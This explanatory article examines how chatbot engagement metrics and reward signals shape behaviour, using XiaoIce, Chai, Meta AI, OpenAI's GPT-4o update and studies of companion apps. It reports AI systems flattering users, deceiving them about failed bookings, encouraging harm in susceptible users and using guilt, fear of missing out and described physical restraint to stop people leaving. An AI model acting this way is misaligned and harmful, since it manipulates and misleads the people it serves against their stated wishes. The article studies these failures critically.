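# Designing Conversational AI Whose Success Metrics Reward Ending the Interaction

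## What counts as success for a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Chatbots include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the bots that answer for banks and airlines, and companion apps, which companies sell as a friend, partner or character. A company that runs a chatbot judges how well it is doing by a number called a success metric. Often this is an engagement metric, which rises with use, such as time spent, messages sent or days active. Engagement metrics are easy to collect, and people do tend to use things they find useful. But a conversation that continues after it should have ended also scores higher.

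One example is XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Some time after midnight, a woman waiting for a late train told it she was exhausted and said good night. XiaoIce answered that it wasn't sleepy yet, and she stayed. A few messages later they exchanged goodbyes, but she restarted the conversation herself. When she insisted that this time she really was saying good night, XiaoIce replied that it was nearly time for good morning. Soon it asked whether she ever felt lonely, and the conversation turned to her love life. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) prints the exchange. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes what appears to be the same one and reports that it lasted 31 minutes and 34 turns, a turn being one message and its reply.

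XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per conversation, so by its makers' measure this one, at 34, was unusually good. Judged by the wish the woman opened with, it went wrong at the first reply. It is harder to know what she thought of it on reflection. Shum and colleagues report that she felt much better at the end and complimented the chatbot, and the talk may have done her good. But the score counts only turns, so it would have been the same if the conversation had just kept her up late.

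A company can also measure the length of a session, which is one continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot, in turns or minutes. Retention is the share of users who are still using a product a given number of days after they first used it, and churn is users giving it up for good. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, someone who gets a recipe in two minutes and comes back the next evening shortens the average session but raises retention.

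OpenAI's public figures mostly measure how many people use its products and how often, which doesn't show how their conversations ended. The company announced more than one billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) had treated more frequent use over time as a sign of deepening adoption. OpenAI also uses such numbers as internal targets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber cancellations remained a problem. By December 2026 the reported figure was 1.2 billion weekly users, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed to OpenAI's own acknowledgement that multiple accounts,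 devices and cookies can lead it to count one person more than once.

### The metric, the reward and the rule

A success metric is a measure that managers read on a dashboard. A reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. In reinforcement learning, the training method discussed here, the developer has the model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Since nobody can grade millions of replies by hand, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a reply would get. A product rule is ordinary software around the model, such as a time limit, that takes effect regardless of what the model has learned.

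XiaoIce's logs held a text conversation of more than 29 hours, and its designers set a 30-minute timeout on each session so that people in very long conversations would have to take small breaks. ChatGPT suggests breaks rather than requiring them. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), since August 2025 it has shown people in long sessions a message asking whether this is a good time for a break, with a button to continue.

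Keeping the three apart matters in practice because a company can remove time spent from its dashboard without changing the reward. It can also put a time limit on a model trained to hold attention, so that the limit and the training work against each other. And it can truthfully say that it never trained a model to maximise use, even though use still shaped the model it released.

That last possibility works indirectly. Before a release, developers usually build several versions of a model and compare them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process at the time. The company trained models with a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. It then put the candidates that came through training through fixed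 test sets, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks, followed by an A/B test on a small number of users. In the A/B test, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and people then decided which version to release.

In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had by then become an important yardstick for the product team. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation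 going. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

On this account, daily return could shape the model even if no step of training rewarded it, because choosing among candidates is a coarse form of optimisation. In an idealised case, five candidates pass every other check and their return rates differ by chance, along a bell curve. Releasing the one with the highest rate puts the released model, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical candidate. These increases can add up if each update starts from the last winner, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Selecting for a high return rate also selects for any trait that helped to produce it, such as flattery.

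Data from users can also go straight into the reward. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal holding flattery in check. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, describes a broader practice in which ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and engineers trained GPT-4o on which ones people picked. Because the model was popular, they kept relying on those signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff. Although thumbs-up ratings measure approval and return visits measure use, both happened to favour the same candidate model in April 2025.

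Each of these numbers is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what one cares about. OpenAI has said that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent, and that it also tracks whether they return. It is easier to set goals for return visits than for whether people did what they came for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose aims included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

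### When every turn had a price

Builders of earlier, task-oriented dialogue systems took the opposite view of length. These systems help a person do one definite thing, such as find a restaurant, book a flight or get directions, and for years researchers trained them to finish quickly. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes the typical approach as a small penalty for each turn and a large bonus at the end of a successful conversation. The system in the paper gave callers on a live telephone line information about roughly 150 restaurants and other venues around Cambridge, England. It lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 for success, so a successful call scored 14 if it took six turns and 8 if it took twelve.

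The scheme became standard enough that researchers built it into a shared benchmark. In *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) used the same 20 points less the number of turns across 18 tasks in which a simulated customer looked for a restaurant or a laptop. Saying goodbye was one of the few actions the system could choose, alongside asking for a detail, confirming one or offering a result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) explicitly states the premise that "shorter dialogue is better", and *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-oriented Dialog System* (2023) still subtracts a small amount for every turn.

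Treating a shorter call as a better one makes sense for a restaurant line, because people call with a goal and not for the conversation itself. The dialogues recorded by Su and colleagues fit this premise reasonably well. Successful ones averaged fewer than ten turns, while many of the longest failures, at over fifteen turns, formed a separate cluster. Other failures were scattered through the data, so a short call did not guarantee a satisfied caller.

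The bonus was the harder part, because someone has to decide whether the call succeeded. Su and colleagues describe a paid volunteer testing such a system who was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The volunteer got the restaurant and the number, said thanks and goodbye, and rated the call a success. The automatic check marked it as a failure because nobody had mentioned the address. Success is even harder to judge with real callers, who have no assigned task to check against. Many won't stay on the line to rate the call, and asking them to do so makes it longer. The Cambridge group therefore used a reward model that learned to estimate success during live use, and asked callers for a rating only when the estimate was uncertain.

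### XiaoIce and the long conversation

Social chatbots had no task to complete, so their designers needed another measure of success. Shum and colleagues proposed the average number of conversation-turns per session (CPS), and wrote that a higher CPS meant a better engaged chatbot. They also set targets for existing types of system: one turn for a web search, one to three for a personal assistant, three to seven for a task such as customer service or travel planning, and ten or more for a social chatbot.

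One of their examples shows how a chatbot gets the extra turns. A user asks XiaoIce the time. XiaoIce has the answer but replies with a remark meant to draw the user out, gives the time only at the end of the exchange, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. The scoring on the Cambridge restaurant line would have treated this as a fault and deducted a point for each extra turn.

By this measure XiaoIce did very well. It averaged 5 conversation turns per session (CPS) at its launch in May 2014, 19 by August 2015 and 23 a year later, and it stayed at 23 through 2018 while its active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's own user study. In the formal description by Zhou and colleagues, expected CPS is also the reward the chatbot is meant to maximise. But the working system was made of separately built modules that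 the team improved by trial and error, and the paper leaves it to future work to prove that a single mathematical framework would help build such a system. So CPS, like return rates later at OpenAI, influenced the system largely by guiding what people chose to build and keep.

Zhou and colleagues recognized that conversation-turns per session (CPS) can be misleading over short periods. Skills such as checking the weather or switching on a lamp often lower CPS at first because they finish the job faster, so a team that cared only about this month's figure would leave them out. A chatbot can also raise its CPS by answering everything with a bland question, such as asking what the user means. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and a long period, typically one to six months. They argued that, over that time, people tire of a chatbot that stalls and stop using it,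 whereas useful skills build trust and bring people back.

Averaging CPS (conversation turns per session) over a longer period helps against tricks that bore people, but it is not enough alone. The average includes only sessions that take place, so a user who has left for good no longer contributes to it. The designers also tracked the number of active users, which does register the loss. A longer average gives no protection against a chatbot that people find hard to put down, because such a chatbot scores well both this month and in six months. Zhou and colleagues warn that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality might set expectations no human could meet, and that users might become addicted after very long use. As safeguards, they added a session timeout and the option of suggesting bed to someone who starts a long conversation at two in the morning, but they did not change the metric.

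Today's general assistants inherit both traditions. One person may ask ChatGPT for a tax deadline and later talk to it about a divorce in the same window, and neither "shorter is better" nor "longer is better" fits both uses.

### Three ways a conversation ends

Most conversations end when the user says goodbye or stops replying. The log looks much the same whether the person got what they wanted or gave up. The chatbot can influence how easy it is to leave. If a woman waiting for her train says good night, the chatbot can say good night back without needing any special feature.

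In a model-initiated ending, the chatbot closes the conversation so that the user cannot send anything more in it. Saying goodbye does not count, because the user can still reply. A timeout like XiaoIce's does not count either, because it is triggered by elapsed time regardless of the conversation's content.

A hand-off passes the user from the chatbot to a human, such as a support agent, a crisis line worker or a clinician. The user's problem may be far from solved at that point, and the conversation about it may continue for hours with that person.

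Each of these endings is good if the user has what they came for or has been passed safely to someone better placed to help. Each can also go badly, as when a caller hangs up in frustration, a chatbot cuts off someone who was about to disclose something serious, or a user is transferred to a support queue where nobody picks up. Counting turns or minutes does not distinguish the good endings from the bad ones.

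## What happens when a chatbot is optimised to keep people talking?

XiaoIce's designers counted conversation turns and used the count to guide their design. In 2023 Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, automated the process. Its software estimated how likely the user was to write back after each possible reply, then sent the reply with the highest estimate. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai built the system and how it affected live conversations. The models were tiny by current standards, but the method doesn't depend on their size.

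### How Chai turned a metric into a filter

Chai's metric was mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages a user sends per session. For m sessions in which users sent n₁, n₂, …, nₘ messages,

MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / m

This gives one number for a whole group of users, whereas a reward model needs a verdict on each reply. Paying people to grade replies is slow and expensive, so Chai took the verdicts from its own logs. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with N replies, the label for reply number i is therefore

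yᵢ = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise

With K = 1, only the last reply gets a 0. With K = 2, the last two do.

Chai then trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. This reward model estimated the probability that the conversation would continue after a given reply. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Each time a user wrote, GPT-J drafted four replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This filtering left GPT-J's weights unchanged, but Irvine and colleagues regarded it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would have changed them.

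In A/B tests, filtering a chatbot's replies with a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations 51% longer than with the same chatbot unfiltered. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70%, but the largest figure in the detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better-tuned chatbot. In a separate month-long test, the best filter raised retention at day 30 by 30% in relative terms, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have stayed, about 13 did.

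Chai trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. According to the fitted line, more data alone raised the gain from roughly 4% to 34%, with no sign of levelling off. Giving the reward model more of the conversation as input added another 14 points, bringing the total close to the 50% that Chai measured. Because every conversation produces labels automatically, a popular app collects them faster than a small one, and its filter improves faster too.

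These figures exclude the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, Chai logged 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but about 1 in 1,000 ran past 5,000. A few conversations that long can skew an average, so the team calculated MCL only from conversations of at most 100 messages. That is a reasonable statistical choice, but it means the reported gains don't cover the heaviest use, where one would look first for trouble.

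### Why a perfect goodbye counts as a failure

Suppose a man opens the app because he can't work out how to apologise to his sister. The chatbot asks what happened, suggests some wording and helps him shorten it. In its tenth reply it wishes him luck, and he closes the app and calls her. With K = 1, the first nine replies get a 1 and the tenth gets a 0.

Now suppose the tenth reply had been an insult and he had closed the app in disgust. The labels would be exactly the same.

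If he had got the right wording in the first reply and left, that session would have contributed a single 0. In a session of N replies, where N is at least K, the share that counts as engaging is (N − K)/N. With K = 1, that is 0% for one reply, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Raising K doesn't help, because with K = 2 the ninth of ten replies also scores 0, and that may be the one containing the words he used. Chai got its longest conversations with K = 2.

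The label has some use. Insults and nonsense drive people away in the middle of conversations as well as at the end, so across millions of examples the reward model learns to score them low. The problem arises when a conversation reaches a natural stopping point. Suppose the man writes "thanks, good night", and three of the four drafts wish him good night while the fourth asks what his sister said the last time they argued. If questions like that have usually drawn an answer, the fourth draft scores highest and he sees the question. A company can end up with a chatbot that delays goodbyes even though nobody designed it to.

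### Rewarding the replies people like

A developer can reward approval, such as a thumbs-up, instead of conversation length. This still links training to engagement, but more weakly. Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can leave a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

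The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of Llama, Meta's language model, that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Since only about 1 in 1,000 replies receives a heart, that is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. That version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

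One of the two heart-trained versions also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, against 0.7% for the version trained without hearts, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. The model learned this association, and it answered one user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day.

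Rewarding hearts repeats Chai's error in reverse. Chai's label marks every last reply as a failure, whereas hearts favour last replies, and neither shows whether the user was finished. A developer who only wants shorter conversations could get them by rewarding hearts, but they would be no better for the user.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which used thumbs ratings as one of its rewards, did more serious damage. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential.

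OpenAI missed the problem because none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI trusted good test results over its testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

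How much the thumbs ratings contributed to this is less clear. OpenAI blamed the combination of changes in the update, while the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. User approval is part of the cause in both accounts.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from flattery. But the late-March version it restored was one of those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too "sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August.

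### When two users in a hundred are susceptible

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that optimising for approval can have much worse results. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies up or down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

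The simulated users made four kinds of request across 128,000 opening prompts. Some talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, some asked whether they should try something harmful, some asked it to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and some raised a political topic. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, playing down risks, claiming that failed bookings had gone through and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model, developed similar problems.

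In those runs, every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The team therefore repeated the therapy runs with smaller shares of susceptible users, down to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others sound advice.

Training favours singling out susceptible users because doing so raises the model's average score. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and each liked reply scores +1 and each disliked reply −1. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly averages 1.00. The gain over giving everyone sound advice is only 0.04, but training pushes towards even small gains. The susceptible users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or relied heavily on the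 chatbot, and the result held when the researchers removed those hints but left other differences between the groups.

The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to screen out bad conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

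No real people took part. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some users reward harm, so the study shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and the model behaved no worse, so the experiment offers no evidence of slow manipulation in long conversations.

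Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, but the same reasoning applies to conversation length. If a certain treatment keeps a few people talking but would drive most others away, a model rewarded for longer conversations earns more reward by treating only those few that way. An A/B test that averages over all users would barely detect the effect.

### What Meta and OpenAI have disclosed

Meta has since described training for engagement on a far larger scale than Chai's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The two metrics were breadth, roughly the share of days on which a user engaged, and depth, the amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of the next eight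 versions raised both in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they found them. Meta also trained a model to predict whether the user would write back within ten minutes, which is Chai's label for K = 1 with a time limit. Meta used these predictions to help select which sampled replies went into the training data. It chose not to use them, or similar predictions of thumbs-up ratings, as a direct reward, because such signals are too easy to game. For example, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so a model trained to maximise thumbs-up ratings learns to flatter users and wish them good night.

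The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, yet the depth of real engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the reward model may be a poor guide to engagement. This limit keeps a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but it does not address how engagement affects users, and Meta ran its safety checks separately.

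OpenAI's disclosures are less direct. It has trained models on user approval, and return rates have influenced which version it released. Its post-mortem of the GPT-4o update does not list session length or return visits among the rewards, but the list ends in "and so on". In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback, but did not explain how. That December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google, and his memo asked for "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*.

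At least one later change suggests a move away from prolonging conversations. The default model that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Overall, Meta has trained characters for engagement, and OpenAI has trained on approval and consulted return rates. These accounts don't show whether OpenAI has ever rewarded a model directly for long sessions or return visits, or whether Meta still trains its characters this way.

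### Is continued use a sign of value?

The usual defence of engagement metrics is that people keep using what is good for them. OpenAI gives this as its reason for tracking return visits, and Irvine and colleagues make a similar argument about long conversations. Some evidence supports this. When Chai delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with a two-second delay they became 6% shorter. Faster replies are better for users, and the metric reflected that. As Meta raised engagement with its characters, unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%.

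Chai's data allow a stricter test. The app has a button that replaces a reply the user doesn't like. Irvine and colleagues built one filter to predict whether the user would write back, a second to predict whether the user would not press that button, and a third to predict both. They tested each filter on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one that had no filter.

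| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Conversation length is a poor sign of value, and a poor target even for a company that cares only about keeping its users. The first filter lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest people of the three. The second hardly lengthened conversations and did twice as well on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between the first two filters is probably real, while the gap between the second and third could be chance. The 30% gain in retention that made the paper's headline came with conversations 17% longer, well short of 70%.

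Retention does better on this test, since people returned to a chatbot that gave them fewer replies they wanted to replace. But it was a poor guide to quality in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that drew more people back each day. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using it every day, and some of them protested (Fortune, 2026). They may have found it more useful than its successors or come to depend on it, and their daily visits would look the same either way.

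## What do companion apps do when a user says goodbye?

A goodbye is easier to interpret than a daily visit because the user has said they want to leave. If the app's next reply keeps them in the conversation, it goes against that stated wish, which anyone can check in the log.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) counted how often people say goodbye to chatbots, recorded how six popular companion apps replied, and ran three experiments on the effects of such replies. Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, explained their commercial appeal in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Users who say goodbye voluntarily signal that they are about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to act on that signal.

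### How often people say goodbye

Many people close an app without saying goodbye, so the team first checked whether goodbyes were common enough to matter. They searched three sets of conversations for any of 60 parting phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found goodbyes in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion. The third set came from an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week, and 11.8% of its 2,198 conversations included a goodbye.

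Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and in some of the data more than half of the longest ones did. Part of that rise may be because the search covered the whole conversation, and a longer text has more chances to contain a parting phrase. Still, the people who talk most seem to be the most likely to say they are leaving. Neither Cleverbot nor Flourish is a typical companion app, so these figures don't show how often users of Replika or Character.AI say goodbye.

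### How six apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and Flourish. The first four offer a choice of characters, while Replika and Flourish each have a single companion. The researchers ran 200 conversations on each app. GPT-4o played the user, opening with a casual question or remark and keeping the conversation going for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's next reply. The user's side of all 1,200 conversations was therefore simulated, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells".

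Two authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and cover the 1,000 farewells sent to the five apps other than Flourish.

| Tactic | Example | Replies per 1,000 farewells |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
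| Fear of missing out (FOMO) | The chatbot mentions a selfie it took today and asks if the user wants to see it | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as though the user had not said it | 12 |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none.

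Excluding Flourish, the apps in the paper gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 farewells, an average of 37.4%. Some of these replies combined two tactics. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31.2%. The abstract of the paper's first version gave 43%, and the discussion in the latest version still gives the figure as "nearly half".

The average also combines very different replies. Friends often say "leaving already?" to each other and mean it kindly, but few people would take a description of someone seizing their arm that way. The audit's design may also have produced some of the milder replies. GPT-4o had instructions to ask follow-up questions, so it seemed interested and then left after four exchanges. "You're leaving already?" is a more natural response to that than to a goodbye after an hour. But 246 of the 1,000 farewells drew a tactic outside the premature-exit category.

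Flourish is the best evidence that a companion app doesn't have to manipulate users who say goodbye. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate on farewells like these is probably below about 1.5%. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would not manipulate users. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time.

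Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways for us to credit its business model. It is a wellness product, so its developers had reason to give it a calm, professional manner, and it doesn't offer millions of characters to flirt or quarrel with. Replika is a closer comparison because it is also a single companion marketed as caring, and its rate was 31%. Even so, with only one clean app, we can't separate the effect of the business model from that of the app's purpose.

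### What the replies do to people

De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, Jessie, on GPT-4 to test whether such replies keep people talking. On May 24, 2025, they paid 1,178 American adults $3 each to talk to it, and kept 1,161 after comprehension checks. After 15 minutes, participants had to send one of three farewells. Jessie then gave one of six scripted replies, assigned at random. One was a warm, neutral goodbye, and the other five each used a different one of the tactics, excluding the one where the chatbot ignores the goodbye. Participants could leave immediately by clicking a button and confirming, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

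The table gives the average activity after Jessie's reply, with the multiple of the neutral goodbye in brackets.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| FOMO | 97.8 (6.1×) | 3.60 (15.7×) | 17.4 (7.0×) |
| Restraint | 63.3 (4.0×) | 1.59 (6.9×) | 16.1 (6.5×) |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 (3.5×) | 1.46 (6.3×) | 13.8 (5.6×) |
| Premature exit | 43.1 (2.7×) | 0.98 (4.3×) | 10.5 (4.2×) |
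| Emotional neglect | 41.7 (2.6×) | 0.93 (4.0×) | 9.9 (4.0×) |

Every tactic raised all three measures, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The abstract's claim that manipulative farewells boost engagement "by up to 14×" is true only of the number of messages sent after a FOMO farewell. People sent 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.37 more than that after a FOMO one, an increase of between 14 and 15 times the neutral figure. Time and words rose six- to sevenfold.

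The multiple for messages is so large mainly because the baseline is so small. People who got a neutral goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least three quarters of them sent none. The FOMO reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds, in which they wrote about 15 more words, in messages averaging roughly five words each. The effect on one evening is modest, but a company with millions of users could produce it in many conversations a day.

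To find out why people stayed, the team asked participants afterwards to rate how angry, curious and guilty they had felt right after Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to go on. They then tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra activity. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of FOMO on all three measures. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of the effects. This analysis rests on correlations between people's ratings and their behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than the results in the table, which come from random assignment.

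Two of the researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant sent at least one more message after the chatbot's reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. These repeated goodbyes would raise the chatbot's score on a metric that counts messages.

Many users were polite about leaving. Even after the reply about grabbing their arm, 43.5% softened their exit, and one person offered to come back after eight that evening. Another told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough" while trying to leave despite its pleas. About a third of the restraint group pushed back, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" In the FOMO group, by contrast, everyone showed curiosity, typically by asking what the one more thing was, and only 4.1% reacted badly.

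One weakness of the experiment is that its comparison reply, "Goodbye and take care," closes the conversation, while most of the manipulative replies contain a question or a promise that invites an answer. None of the six groups got a harmless reply that also invited an answer, such as asking whether the user needed anything else. Some of the effect may therefore come from leaving the exchange open, which a reply can do without being manipulative.

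The participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the results could understate how people respond to a companion they have talked to for months. On the other hand, someone in a paid study may reply because the task seems unfinished. Participants did not know they would earn a bonus of 17 cents for each extra minute, so they can't have stayed for it.

### Does a longer conversation make people easier to hold?

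In early June 2025 the team repeated the FOMO test with 1,160 people from a nationally representative American sample. Half talked to Jessie for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and half for 15. The FOMO reply again raised all three measures, and the effect was about the same after 5 minutes as after 15.

This experiment also gave clearer evidence on motives. The FOMO reply made people want to hear the rest without making the conversation more appealing. People who got it rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100 in both groups, compared with 50 to 52 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Ratings of how enjoyable it would be to continue did not differ reliably between the two replies, at about 57 for each.

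The result shows that these tactics don't need a long build-up. It provides little evidence about real attachment, because the difference between 5 and 15 minutes is tiny compared with months of daily conversation. The team also tested only FOMO here, and the curiosity it provokes may be the feeling that depends least on a relationship. A plea such as "I need you" might well work better on someone who has come to care about the companion.

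### Which tactics would make people quit?

A manipulative goodbye could backfire if it made people quit the app. In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a fictional company, Companiona. They read a two-line exchange in which a user says "I'm going to head off now" and the app gives either one of the same five manipulative replies or a flat "Okay. That's all for now." They then rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app (churn intent) and to speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued.

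| Reply | Churn intent | Negative word of mouth | Perceived liability | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat goodbye | 45.6 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 37.4 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 31.0 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 60.7 | 20.5 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 65.8 | 16.2 |
| FOMO | 43.0 | 35.6 | 63.8 | 17.2 |

Restraint and emotional neglect did badly on all four measures. Pressure to respond raised churn intent and negative word of mouth, and premature exit raised only perceived liability. FOMO had no reliable effect on any of the measures, and churn intent was slightly lower after it than after the flat goodbye.

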